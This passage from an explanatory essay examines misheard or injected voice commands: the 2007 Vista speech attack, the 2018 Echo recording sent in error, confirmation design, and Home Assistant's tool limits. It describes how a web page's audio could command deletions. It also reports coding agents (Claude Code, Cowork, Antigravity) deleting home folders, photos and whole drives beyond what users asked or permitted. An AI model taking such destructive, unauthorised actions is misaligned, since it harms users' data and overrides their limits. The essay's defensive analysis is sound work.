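An accidental mishearing is much less likely than an attack to reach that worst case. A single wrong word might have selected the wrong folder, but further mishearings were unlikely to answer "yes", find the recycle bin, empty it and answer "yes" again. An attacker chooses the most harmful sequence and plays it in order, though recognition errors can still stop it. The full sequence had 13 short phrases, so if the recogniser caught each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the sequence would succeed about half the time ($0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$). At 90%, it would succeed about a quarter of the time. These accuracy figures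 are invented, but an attacker whose website had many visitors could tolerate either success rate.

An agent with a shell has less of this protection against accidents, because one misheard sentence can replace the whole sequence and skip the recycle bin.

### Microsoft's reply and the severity score

Adrian Stone, a program manager at Microsoft's Security Response Center, answered on the centre's blog on 31 January. Stone accepted that the attack was "technically possible" but said it required the user to have activated and configured speech recognition, and the computer to have a microphone and speakers, both switched on. A user sitting at the computer would hear the commands and see their effects. By default, speech could not operate the UAC prompt. The position of the speakers and microphone, feedback between them and unclear speech would also make an attack harder. Stone concluded that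 there was "little if any need to worry".

The security company Symantec told its customers that the risk was greater than Microsoft had suggested, according to CRN's *Microsoft Confirms Vista Speech Attack Tactic*. *Simon says*, a post from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, described a scenario in which one computer shouts commands in a large trading room in the middle of the night. It also noted that a downloaded program could exploit a second, unrelated flaw to gain administrator rights, bypassing UAC.

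The flaw received the number CVE-2007-0675 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2007-0675 Detail*, published on 2 February 2007, describes a web page whose embedded sound can "delete arbitrary files". INCIBE's *CVE-2007-0675* (2007), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 7.6 out of 10, or "High", under version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. CERT.hr's *CVE-2007-0675* (2007), from the Croatian equivalent, shows the parts: 10.0 for impact, the maximum, and 4.9 for exploitability, which is low because the attack needs unusual conditions. The scoring system combines them as

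$$1.176 \times (0.6 \times 10.0 + 0.4 \times 4.9 - 1.5) \approx 7.6.$$

The impact figure looks too high for Vista because it is based on a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability across the system, which UAC helped prevent. Rating all three losses as "partial", which fits an attacker confined to one user's rights, would lower the score to 5.1, or "Medium", closer to Microsoft's own rating. Microsoft (2008) rated the flaw "Moderate" for Vista when it released a security update in June 2008. It also classed the flaw as remote code execution, which conceded that an attacker could do more than delete files.

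The update stopped two speech components from running inside Internet Explorer. It contained no new program code, so it can't have made the recogniser filter out sound from the computer's speakers. Vista's first service pack, a larger collection of fixes, had already dealt with the flaw, but Microsoft did not describe how. Echo cancellation came with Windows 7. Microsoft's *What’s new in Windows Speech Recognition?*, written in January 2009, describes it mainly as a way to improve accuracy for people without headsets. The same post says that, for security, the recogniser would switch off by default after "stop listening", whereas Vista had left it in a sleep mode from which it could be woken.

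### Whether the argument holds for always-listening devices

For Vista in 2007, Microsoft was probably right that few people would suffer. Most users never turned speech recognition on, and many who did would have worn the kind of headset Phillips recommends, which keeps sound from the speakers out of the microphone. As of June 2008, Microsoft knew of no attacks. That isn't strong evidence, since someone who came back to an empty documents folder might not have suspected a web page, but nothing suggests widespread harm.

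Microsoft's argument relies on several unlikely conditions all holding at once, but a device that always listens for a wake word meets some of them by design. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 Vista computer in 50 had speech recognition on, half of those used open speakers, and in 1 case in 10 nobody was close enough to intervene. The attack could then have worked on 1 computer in 1,000 at a given moment. A smart speaker's microphone and loudspeaker are always on, which removes the two conditions that Microsoft listed first and raises the figure a hundredfold, to 1 in 10. The need for clear commands and a well-placed microphone and speaker also offers less protection, because manufacturers build these devices to pick up ordinary speech from across a room.

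A person within earshot is also a weaker safeguard than Stone implied. Microsoft told BBC News (*Vista has speech recognition hole*) that the user was unlikely to be out of the room, but people leave smart speakers running in empty rooms. Even someone in the room may not notice, since many of these devices have no screen and a spoken exchange is easy to ignore. People were within earshot of the Amazon Echo that sent a private recording in 2018, since it was responding to household talk.

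Unlike Vista, many newer devices cancel their own output, which would make the original attack much harder. But echo cancellation removes only sound that the device itself is playing. In a message that Dan Clemens (2007) quoted, Ou had already raised the possibility of a television programme giving the commands, and suggested using several microphones to work out where a voice was coming from. Two days later Ou asked Microsoft for a wake word that each user could choose and a recogniser that went to sleep after five idle minutes. A private wake word would defeat a recording made for everyone, but it would not help an owner who says the word and is then misheard.

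The remaining item on Stone's list, the UAC prompt, was the only one that didn't depend on the room or who was in it. A smart speaker without a screen or keyboard has no obvious place for such a prompt, so the developer has to decide in advance which actions speech can trigger.

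## Amazon Echo, 2018: a small command set that still sent a private recording

Amazon had made that decision for the Echo, its smart speaker, and Alexa, the voice service behind it. In 2018 a customer could ask Alexa to play music, set a timer, turn on a light or send a message to someone in a contact list, but not to run arbitrary commands. Like Vista's speech recognition, Alexa did not then use a large language model. In May a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that an Echo had recorded them talking at home and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees.

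### Four mistakes in a row

The wife, who gave only her first name, Danielle, told her story to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. The family had Amazon devices in every room to control the heat, lights and security system. The employee called from Seattle, 176 miles away, and told them to unplug the devices because someone was hacking them. The husband did not believe it until the employee mentioned the couple's conversation about hardwood floors.

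Nobody had hacked anything. Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, printed the company's explanation, which has four steps:

1. A word in the couple's conversation sounded like "Alexa" and woke the Echo.
2. Alexa interpreted the talk that followed as a "send message" request and asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list and asked, "[contact name], right?"
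4. It interpreted yet more conversation as "right", and the message went.

Danielle said the device never gave an audible warning. Both accounts could be true if the Echo spoke too quietly for two people in conversation to notice. Amazon (2018) told two US senators in a letter that a blue light also comes on while an Echo streams sound to the company, but that a tone marking the start and end of streaming was optional.

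The senators, Jeff Flake and Chris Coons, had written that they were concerned the device "performed precisely how it was designed", according to GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*. By Amazon's account they were right, since Alexa asked the same questions it would have asked someone who wanted to send a message. Amazon replied that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. That count excludes anyone who never found out, and the Portland couple found out only because the recipient called them. A year earlier, according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*, a man in North Carolina had reported that an Echo sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent.

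### What the closed list could and could not limit

The short list of commands limited the damage. Alexa could send the recording only to someone in the contact list, and it could not have erased a computer or installed a program, however many requests it misheard. But sending a message was a permitted action, so the list did not stop Alexa from sending the recording.

A message has two arguments, a recipient and some content. Amazon's software could check the recipient against the contact list, and the employee was on it. The content was whatever the microphone had picked up, and no schema can separate a remark about flooring from a medical diagnosis. The harm depends on both the recipient and the content. A conversation about floors is unsettling for an employee to receive, but one about whether to dismiss that employee would have been much worse. Unlike a timer's values, a family's possible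 conversations are too varied for a developer to review in advance.

Amazon's letter gives a milder example, in which Alexa sets a kitchen timer for 13 minutes instead of 30 and the customer can correct it after hearing the reply. But the recipient of a message may already be listening to it by the time anyone hears "message sent".

Amazon offered to disable Alexa's communication features for Danielle's household while keeping the smart-home controls, but she had already unplugged the devices and wanted a refund. The offer applied the principle of least privilege to a single home. If the features had been disabled earlier, Alexa could not have sent the recording. The family used its Echos mainly for heat, lights and security, and might not have missed the messaging feature.

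Restaurant orders are easier to limit because the argument most likely to cause trouble is often a number. In 2025, the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* described a clip in which a customer "seemingly crashed the system" by ordering 18,000 cups of water. BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* reported that the prank failed and an employee took over. The BBC also mentions a McDonald's case that is closer to the Portland one because the customer did not intend the order. The system misinterpreted what someone said and added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets.

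Ordering water or nuggets is a permitted action, and a maximum quantity in the schema would reject the absurd orders. Large parties would occasionally have to order from a member of staff, which is a minor inconvenience. Staff can also catch a strange order before anyone cooks it. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reports that the chain has kept expanding the technology, from over 500 restaurants at the time of the BBC's report to more than 890 by July 2026. A private conversation has no equivalent of a maximum quantity. Amazon could have capped the length of a recording, but 20 seconds was enough to expose a private conversation in North Carolina.

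### Why the errors came together

Amazon's statement called the string of events unlikely. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each of the four errors has a 1% chance. If they are independent, all four coincide with probability

$$0.01^4 = 10^{-8},$$

or once in 100 million times. Even that would not mean never. Amazon's letter says that customers talk to Alexa billions of times a month, and a billion opportunities a month would produce ten such incidents.

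But the errors were not independent, because one continuing conversation supplied the sound for all four. Two people who weren't talking to the Echo when it woke were still not talking to it when it asked for a name. The correct calculation uses the chance of each error given the ones before it:

$$P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\,P(E_3 \mid E_1, E_2)\,P(E_4 \mid E_1, E_2, E_3).$$

To see how much this matters, keep the average chance of each error at 1% but let it depend on the room. Suppose that 5% of the time people are chatting near the device in a way that can confuse it, that each error then has a 20% chance, separately from the others, and that at all other times none of them occurs. The average for each is still 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. The chance of all four is now

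$$0.05 \times 0.2^4 = 0.00008,$$

or 1 in 12,500, which is 8,000 times the earlier figure. These inputs are also invented, and almost certainly too high, since they would imply 80,000 incidents a month from a billion opportunities. The size of the gap between the two calculations is what matters.

In the same example, the spoken confirmation would stop only 80 of every 100 unwanted messages, because those messages start when the room is full of talk and a false "right" is more likely. A developer who measured how often a false "right" occurred over all hours of the day would get 1% and might expect the confirmation to stop 99.

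Alexa's design may also have made one error more likely to lead to another. The wake word protected only the first step, because Alexa reopens the audio stream for follow-up answers when a request takes several exchanges. Dialogue systems commonly use their last question to predict the reply. If Alexa did this, it would have been more likely to interpret the conversation as a name after "To whom?" and as agreement after "right?". People often say "right" to each other in conversation.

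Amazon's letter describes a second check on the wake word, in which more powerful software in the cloud analyses the audio again and shuts off the stream if it can't confirm the word. This should catch many errors made by the small detector on the device. But both checks use the same sound, so a word that sounds like "Alexa" may pass both.

Some developers still rely heavily on this first step. *AnovaX* (2026) describes an assistant for a personal computer that wakes only if it recognises "anova" together with a word or phrase such as "hey" or "wake up", and concludes that a room full of chatter "cannot accidentally trigger an action". Requiring two matches should make false wakes rarer, but the Portland case shows that "cannot" is too strong. Once AnovaX is awake, it passes every phrase it recognises on for planning.

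### What confirmation costs and catches

Designers of telephone booking and timetable services studied confirmation long before the Echo. In an explicit confirmation, the system asks whether it heard correctly and waits for the answer, as in "Do you want to go from Trento to Milan?" In an implicit confirmation, the system repeats what it heard in its next question, as in "At what time do you want to leave Trento for Milan?", and treats it as correct unless the caller objects. Alexa's question "[contact name], right?" was an explicit confirmation.

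In 1993 an Italian laboratory tested two versions of a train-timetable service, one with explicit confirmation and one that mostly confirmed implicitly. Danieli and Gerbino, in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, report the results:

| Callers | Confirmation | Calls that succeeded | Average turns | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 members of the public | Explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
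| 20 members of the public | Implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
| 15 laboratory staff | Explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s |
| 15 laboratory staff | Implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

Calls with explicit confirmation succeeded more often and took about two minutes longer. Confirmation doesn't fully explain either difference, because the explicit version also answered questions about services on the train and kept trying when recognition failed, whereas the other version referred the caller to a human operator. The recogniser got only 52% to 60% of words right. With a modern one, the gain in successful calls would probably be smaller, while the extra questions would take about as long.

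How often people let a mistake through depends heavily on how the system confirms what it heard. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, studied RoomLine, a system for booking meeting rooms. When it asked explicitly about a wrong value, users left the error uncorrected in 29 of 279 cases, or 10%. With implicit confirmation, they left it in 118 of 229, or 51.5%. Some of this was sensible, since users mostly ignored errors that didn't affect the booking, such as an unwanted whiteboard. In 49 of the 118 cases, they tried to correct the value later.

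Users answered "yes" to only 1% of the explicit questions in which RoomLine asked them to confirm a wrong value. Bohus cites a similar study of a Dutch timetable service that found 6%. Most of the errors that got past an explicit question did so because the user tried to change the subject. These results are encouraging for spoken confirmation when someone is using the system on purpose, but they are weak evidence about Portland, where the people in the room did not know there was a question to answer.

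The wording of Alexa's question was also a weakness. Google's *Confirmations*, a guide for designers, separates confirming a parameter, such as a colour or a shoe style, from confirming an action. Amazon told the senators that Alexa confirms important actions, but by its own account the final question named only the contact. Someone who half heard a colleague's name followed by "right?" would not have learned that Alexa was about to send a recording. "Send this recording to [contact name]?" would have given the couple a better chance of stopping it, if they heard the question.

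A system can also use its recognition confidence to decide whether to ask for confirmation. RoomLine scored each value from 0 to 1. It accepted the highest scores outright, used implicit confirmation between 0.5 and 0.8, asked explicitly between 0.3 and 0.5, and rejected anything lower. Higher thresholds produce more needless questions, and lower ones let more errors through. Amazon gave no scores for the Portland conversation, so we can't tell whether a threshold would have stopped the message. Muffled background talk often scores badly, but a clear "right" can score well even when it is meant for someone else. RoomLine raised a value's score to 0.95 if it recognised "yes" or "right" after an explicit question, so it could also have made the Echo's final mistake of treating background talk as confirmation.

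*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) explains that these older methods don't transfer directly to always-listening devices because they were built for one user taking turns with one system, while most of the sound that reaches an open microphone is not addressed to the agent. But the paper also argues that current audio agents overcorrect by leaving out most of the older systems' confirmation methods.

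A confirmation through a second channel, like Vista's UAC prompt, doesn't rely on the same conversation that the device misheard. The Echo could have sent a prompt to the owner's phone, or waited for a press of the action button that some models already had for starting a request. But the owner would then have to find the phone or walk to the speaker, which removes much of the convenience of speech and could exclude people who use speech because they can't easily do either.

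A spoken PIN helps prevent accidental confirmation, because a conversation is very unlikely to contain the right four digits just after the question. But the owner has to remember the PIN and say it where guests can hear it, and the recogniser has to get every digit right. A PIN also gives little protection against a recording of the owner saying it.

The last column of this table is an inference from Amazon's account of the four steps.

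| Confirmation | Cost to the user | Would it have stopped the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Listening for mistakes and objecting in time | No, since nobody knew to object |
| Explicit, spoken | One more question and answer | No, this is what failed |
| Confidence threshold | Extra questions when the score is low | Unknown |
| Spoken PIN | Remembering it and saying it aloud | Very probably |
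| Tap or button press | Reaching a phone or the speaker | Yes, unless someone approved it without reading |

The exception in the last row matters more as prompts become frequent or hard to understand. Most people can judge a request to send a recording to a named contact at a glance, but the same isn't true of approval prompts for shell commands. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, another design guide, reserves explicit confirmation for cases such as low confidence, payments and irreversible actions. Under the same rule, a household would have to tap to approve sending a message, but not setting a timer. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for current voice agents, makes a similar distinction. An agent should clear up any ambiguity before an irreversible operation, but need not do so before a simple lookup.

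Whether an agent has obtained consent is hard to measure. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) scores the proportion of high-risk, irreversible actions that an agent carried out only after explicit confirmation, and treats anything below 1.0 as a critical failure. The Portland incident would look like a success to a judge given only Alexa's interpretation of the conversation, which included a request, a recipient, a question and the answer "right". To mark it as a failure, the judge would need to know that the couple were talking to each other.

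## Home Assistant: a voice agent limited to home-control commands

Amazon offered to switch off messaging for the Portland family only after a recording had reached someone else. Home Assistant lets its owner set such limits in advance, separately for each lock, lamp and sensor. It is open-source software that runs on a computer in the home and controls devices from many manufacturers. Its voice assistant, Assist, receives speech through a phone app, a web page or a voice satellite, which is a small speaker with a microphone. Since June 2024, owners have been able to connect a language model to Assist and let it operate the home, which makes Assist a voice agent in the full sense.

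### The smallest interface

Home Assistant already had four APIs, each a set of requests that other software could use to control it. The developers gave language models the intent system "because it is our smallest API", as they explain in their post *AI agents for the smart home*, which accompanied the June 2024 release. An intent is a named request with a few arguments, such as turning something on or starting a timer. Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* lists about two dozen, for jobs such as dimming lights, pausing music and sending a robot vacuum back to its dock.

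Intents let a model control devices and check their state, but not add or remove devices or do other administrative work. They also don't let it create automations, which are rules that Home Assistant runs on its own, such as turning on the porch light at sunset.

The developers' second reason was accuracy. They wrote that larger interfaces more easily confuse models, especially small ones, and lead them to make incorrect calls. Two engineers at the chip company NVIDIA had told them of a similar finding, that a single agent with complicated instructions for several jobs did worse than several agents with one job each. The post gives no error rates for interfaces of different sizes, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so experiments that vary the number of tools are better evidence. If the developers are right, a small interface both rules out harmful actions and makes the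 model more likely to choose correctly among the actions that remain.

Home Assistant's developers planned many narrow tool interfaces and limited each agent to one at a time. An owner can now give one agent several. Home Assistant's *Ollama*, a guide to running models on the owner's own hardware, still recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities to them. An entity is one thing that Home Assistant can read or control, so a lock with a battery sensor counts as two.

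### What the program enforces

By late 2026, a request had to pass through several layers before it reached a device. Home Assistant's code enforced some of them, while others only gave the model information, which it could misjudge.

Unless the owner adds other tools, Assist can operate only the devices on a list the owner has chosen to expose. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that the list is meant to keep people from inadvertently operating locks and garage doors by voice, a purpose that applies well to misheard requests. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) suggests leaving a door lock off the list and exposing only the sensor that detects whether the door is closed.

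According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, the list starts empty and owners choose which entities to add. However, Linwood reported in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, a thread on the project's forum, that Assist had included one of two door locks by default, when Linwood had expected neither. A user with more than 6,000 entities, who started the thread *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, complained that each new device added all its entities to the list. Both may have been using older versions, and two complaints don't show how common the problem is. An owner with an electronic lock would still do well to check whether it is on the list.

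Home Assistant assembles the model's tools again for each request. According to its developer documentation, the code that supplies a tool can consider which device made the request. A developer could therefore offer a tool to the owner's phone and withhold it from a speaker beside an open window. A guest using a shared speaker gets the same tools as the owner, because Home Assistant identifies the device but not the person talking.

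The tools come in sets, and the owner chooses which sets each agent may use. "Device control" is the 2024 interface, limited to exposed entities. A second set, named "Home Assistant", can read every entity, log and history record and perform any action, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*. Only administrators can use it, and the Ollama guide says it does not work for voice satellites. A request misheard by a kitchen speaker therefore can't reach this set, even if the owner has selected it for that agent. But Assist also takes speech through the phone app, where an administrator talking to the same agent can use the full set.

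When the model makes a call, the program converts the arguments to the right types and validates them against the tool's schema. The tool's developer decides how much the schema excludes. The documentation's example, a tool that tells the time, accepts any text as a time zone, which is harmless because the tool uses the text only to look up a zone.

If a tool fails, Home Assistant catches the error and returns it to the model, which can try again. The sample code allows up to ten rounds of this per request, compared with LiveKit's default of three. Some model providers run their own tools, and those calls do not go through Home Assistant's tools.

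Finally, each tool carries four labels describing how it behaves. The defaults assume the worst:

| Label | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `read_only` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructive` | The tool can change or remove something that exists | Yes |
| `idempotent` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `open_world` | The tool reaches outside Home Assistant | Yes |

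In a conversation with Assist, these labels are only advice. They tell the model how the tool behaves "so it can decide when to call it", and a model that has received "unlock the front door" has good reason to call the tool that unlocks it. Home Assistant can enforce the labels in one other case, when an owner connects an outside app such as ChatGPT or Claude to the home through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI software use tools from other services. If the owner switches on the connection's read-only option, Home Assistant withholds every tool that its author has not marked as read-only.

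Because the defaults are cautious, a tool disappears from the read-only list if its developer forgets the labels, and somebody complains. Saltzer and Schroeder thought omissions should turn out this way. However, the option relies on the label, so a developer who wrongly marks a tool as read-only defeats the filter.

| Layer | Enforced by the program? |
|---|---|
| List of exposed entities | Yes, for the Device control set |
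| Choice of tools for each request | Yes |
| Administrator rule for the wide set | Yes |
| Argument schema | Yes, but only as tightly as its author wrote it |
| Tool descriptions and instructions | No, they inform the model |
| Read-only and destructive labels | Only through the read-only option for outside apps |

### "Don't unlock the front door"

If someone says "Don't unlock the front door" to a voice satellite and the recogniser drops the first word, the agent receives a command to unlock the door. Errors of this kind caused the most incorrect tool calls in SpeechEvalX.

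In a home where the owner has exposed the lock and it needs no code, the misheard sentence may never reach the language model. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* explains that, by default, a simpler program that matches set phrases handles whatever it can, and only the rest goes to the model. The full sentence would probably not match a set phrase, so it would go to the model, which would very likely not unlock the door. If one word is lost and the sentence becomes "Unlock the front door", the phrase matcher can act on it at once because it is a standard command. This order makes simple commands faster and cheaper, but it also means that a misheard request can bypass the component most likely to detect something odd.

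The model would have little to go on anyway. It would receive a sensible request and make a call along these lines:

```
HassTurnOff(name="front door", domain="lock")
```

Home Assistant has used its general on and off intents for locks, with "on" meaning lock and "off" meaning unlock. If the lock is on the list, a mistaken call to unlock it passes every layer, because the tool belongs to the set and both arguments are valid. This is again a wrong value in the right tool. A model could also conceivably unlock the door if the lock is named "Front door" and the recogniser loses the last word of "Turn off the front door light". The same tool turns off the lamps, so a developer can't prevent this by removing it and has to leave the lock off the list of devices instead.

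If the lock is taken off the list of exposed devices, the phrase matcher can't find it by name and the model's tools can't reach it. The agent will probably apologise, or at worst turn off an exposed lamp with a similar name. No transcript can make these tools unlock the door, so nobody has to estimate how often the recogniser drops a "don't".

This also stops "Lock the front door" from working, because exposure applies to the whole lock and can't be set separately for locking and unlocking. Someone in bed can still learn from the door sensor that the door is closed, but not that it is locked. An owner can restore voice locking with a script, a saved sequence of actions, that only locks the door.

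If an administrator gives an agent the wide set of tools and speaks to it through the phone app, the agent can unlock a door even if the lock is hidden from it.

Home Assistant's *Unlock lock* describes an optional code, such as a PIN, for locks that require one. But in Home Assistant's test code from 2024, the standard voice intent sends a lock only its identifier. If unlocking works the same way, the standard command will fail on any lock that requires a code, even when the owner means it.

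An owner who wants to unlock by voice can write a script that takes the code as an argument. After a misheard request, the agent has to prompt for the code, and the door stays locked unless somebody gives it. The model can fill in LiveKit's `read_back` by itself, but it would have to guess the code, and a random guess at four digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. This protection is lost if the owner saves the code inside the script. It can also fail if someone gave the code earlier in the same conversation, because the model may still have it in context and could reuse it. The Ollama connection keeps 20 messages per conversation by default.

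| Setup | After "Unlock the front door", misheard | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on the list, no code | The door unlocks | Nothing |
| Lock on the list, code required | The standard command probably fails | Unlocking by voice, unless a script supplies the code |
| Script that takes a spoken code | The agent asks, and the door stays locked without the code | Some convenience, and some secrecy for the code |
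| Lock off the list | Device control can't unlock the door | Locking and unlocking by voice |
| Lock off the list, script that only locks | Device control can't unlock the door | Unlocking by voice |
| Lock off the list, administrator using the wide set by phone | The door can unlock | Nothing |

The developers are also working on how Assist hears speech. Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the project's announcements, describes a preview feature from December 2026 that sends the sound of a wake word to a larger model to be checked. The announcement's example is a television that says something like "Okay Nabu", one of Assist's wake words, and turns on the living-room lights. The feature is also meant to keep a short pause from ending a command. Both changes should reduce false wakes and cut-off commands, but neither would restore a "don't" that the system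 missed. A history of every action, added in November, would at least help the owner trace a mistaken action afterwards, such as opening a door.

### Scripts as new tools

Owners can extend the small interface. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that once an owner exposes a script to Assist, the script becomes a tool that the model calls directly. A script can use devices that the owner never exposed, which is why the locking script works. It can also use almost anything else Home Assistant can do. For example, the *List of available actions* includes one that opens a web address in the browser of the machine running the system.

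Shell commands are within reach as well. An owner can write a command in Home Assistant's configuration file, and scripts can then run it like any other action. Whether this amounts to arbitrary command execution depends on what the script lets the model fill in. Consider two invented scripts:

```
restart_music_server()
run_on_server(command: text)
```

Both run a shell command, and the owner exposes both with the same switch. The first takes no arguments and runs a command the owner chose in advance, so it lets a misheard sentence cause only one more action. At worst, the music stops for a minute. The second is a shell tool with all the rights of the account that Home Assistant runs under.

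When a command contains filled-in values, Home Assistant starts it in a way that blocks tricks such as adding a second command after a semicolon. This gives no protection if the owner's command is itself a shell that runs whatever text it receives.

Most useful scripts fall between these two. A script that plays one of three playlists in one of four rooms adds 12 actions, all of which the owner can foresee. A script that searches a music library for any title accepts free text, but a misheard title only plays the wrong song. A script that opens any web address on the home's server deserves more suspicion, and a fixed choice of three pages would serve most households as well. An owner therefore has to check both whether a script accepts free text and what it does with that text.

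The guide's advice on arguments is mostly about helping the model fill them in. It tells owners to describe each field's format and constraints in at most 128 characters. One example, for playing music, includes the instruction that two of the arguments "must always be supplied". As with LiveKit's party-size range, the description alone doesn't stop a bad value, so the script itself has to check, and it can stop with an error message that tells the model how to recover. The guide recommends always returning a result, because a model may otherwise treat silence as a failure. If the model then retried a script that opens a gate for ten seconds, the gate could open again.

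Scripts are also easy to overlook because they do not appear in the list of exposed entities in Assist's debugging view. An owner who uses that view to check what the agent can reach will miss the most powerful items, and one script like `run_on_server` is enough to undo the restriction to home-control commands. The guide's limit of 128 tools comes from the model providers' interfaces and has little to do with safety.

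### What owners lose, and how they get it back

The most obvious loss is that users can't create automations by voice. They can tell Assist to "turn off the TV in 15 minutes", since timers can carry a delayed command, but they can't tell Device control to turn off the TV every night at eleven. The user who started the forum thread *What can AI really do with Home Assistant beyond controlling devices and creating automations?* connected a model and tried chatting with it about the state of devices, but decided they would rather describe a need in plain language to an outside AI app and have it build the automation.

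A good reason not to let a kitchen speaker create automations is that a misheard automation, unlike a misheard timer, goes wrong repeatedly. If "Turn the heating off when we leave" becomes "Turn the heating on when we leave", the heating will come on every time the family goes out, until someone notices the bill. An app can show the finished rule on screen before anyone saves it, which is a much better check than hearing it read aloud.

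Home Assistant's developers expected people to want more than home-control commands. When they opened the system to language models, Home Assistant (2024) invited developers of custom integrations (add-ons that connect it to a brand or service) to write their own interfaces with "more advanced access". The project added some of this access itself in the December 2026 release, which lets an AI assistant add integrations, organise rooms and devices, and explain existing automations, under an administrator's control. *HA-MCP*, which is community software, goes further by giving outside AI apps 87 tools for configuring and automating a home. Setting it up involves providing an administrator's access token. If the owner dictates to one of those apps, a misheard request can do far more than it could through a voice satellite.

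Installing such software became easier in November 2026, when Home Assistant built its community store into the settings menu as the Marketplace. Before the first installation, the owner must accept a notice that the project does not test or audit the store's software, and that this software runs inside Home Assistant. The notice concerns the software as a whole, so it may not prompt an owner to consider which new actions speech can trigger.

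The agent can get outside tools in two ways. If the owner connects Assist to another service over MCP, the agent can't use that service's tools until the owner selects them, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client*. But an installed integration can also add tools directly to an existing set, including the one used for Device control, and the developer documentation describes no separate step in which the owner approves them. A household that installs an integration for a new appliance could therefore give its speakers new abilities without intending to.

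The defaults are even looser for outside apps. A new connection offers every set of tools, including sets that integrations add later, and leaves the read-only option off. An administrator has to sign in first, and Claude asks before using a tool unless the user has told it to stop asking. An owner who wants an outside app to control the lights and little else can use a separate Home Assistant address that offers only the Device control set. That address still needs an occasional check, because the read-only option has no effect there, and exposed scripts or newly installed integrations can add tools to the set.

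## OpenClaw: speech connected to an agent with a shell

Two accidents from late 2025 give some idea of how much one wrong shell command can destroy. Both began with typed rather than spoken requests to coding agents.

### Two clean-ups that went too far

In December 2025 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up packages in an old project. The agent wrote a delete command that listed three project folders and `~/`, the shell's shorthand for the user's home folder. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Claude's later diagnosis that the agent had "accidentally included" `~/`. According to Docker, the developer lost the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, years of projects and family photos, and the Mac's password store, which Claude Code needed to log in to its own service. The files could not be recovered because the drive had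 already cleared the freed space.

Docker tells the story to promote its sandboxes for coding agents, but it also cites similar reports from named users. In October 2025, Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had deleted every user-owned file on a Linux system, even though he had not switched off its permission checks. In early 2026, Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, a more general Anthropic agent, to organise a family member's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, and bypassed the Trash. Davidov recovered them because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

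The second accident of late 2025 involved Antigravity, Google's coding tool. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026) dates it to 27 November. A photographer from Greece, who gave the name Tassos M, was building a program to sort photos by rating. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that Tassos M asked the agent to clear the project's cache, but the agent's command targeted the whole D: drive and erased everything there without using the recycle bin. Tassos M had switched on Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking. Most of the lost files had copies on another drive, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), and Google said it was investigating.

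A different Antigravity user reported losing the C: drive, which holds Windows, on 21 July 2026. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user describes telling the agent to stop a download job, delete that session's working folders and start again. The user recovered most of the files from cloud copies but had to reinstall Windows. This is the user's own account, and it is inconsistent about whether the agent asked before deleting.

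In most of these cases the user wanted something deleted, and the agent misjudged how much to delete. The agents received the right words but wrote the wrong command, whereas a mishearing gives the agent the wrong words. These accidents show how much harm a wrong command can do, but not how often a mishearing would lead to one.

### How speech reaches OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. It takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It also accepts speech, through a microphone on a Mac or over the phone. One of its tools, `exec`, runs shell commands.

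OpenClaw's *Voice Wake & Push-to-Talk* describes the Mac version. A recogniser listens continuously for wake words from a table in the settings. It responds only if the speaker pauses for about half a second after the wake word, which should exclude many uses of the word in conversation or on television. The transcript appears on screen as the person talks, and OpenClaw sends it after two seconds of silence. If someone says "Delete the photos" and takes three seconds to add "that came out blurry", OpenClaw sends only the first part. Capture can run for up to two minutes, so it can pick up a lot of overheard talk.

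In wake-word mode, OpenClaw sends the transcript without requiring anyone to approve it. A person watching the screen might spot a wrong word in time, but people often use a wake word because they are across the room or have their hands full. The other mode, push-to-talk, is somewhat safer. The speaker holds down a key to talk, so sound from a film can't trigger a request. After the speaker releases the key, OpenClaw waits briefly so that they can edit the text.

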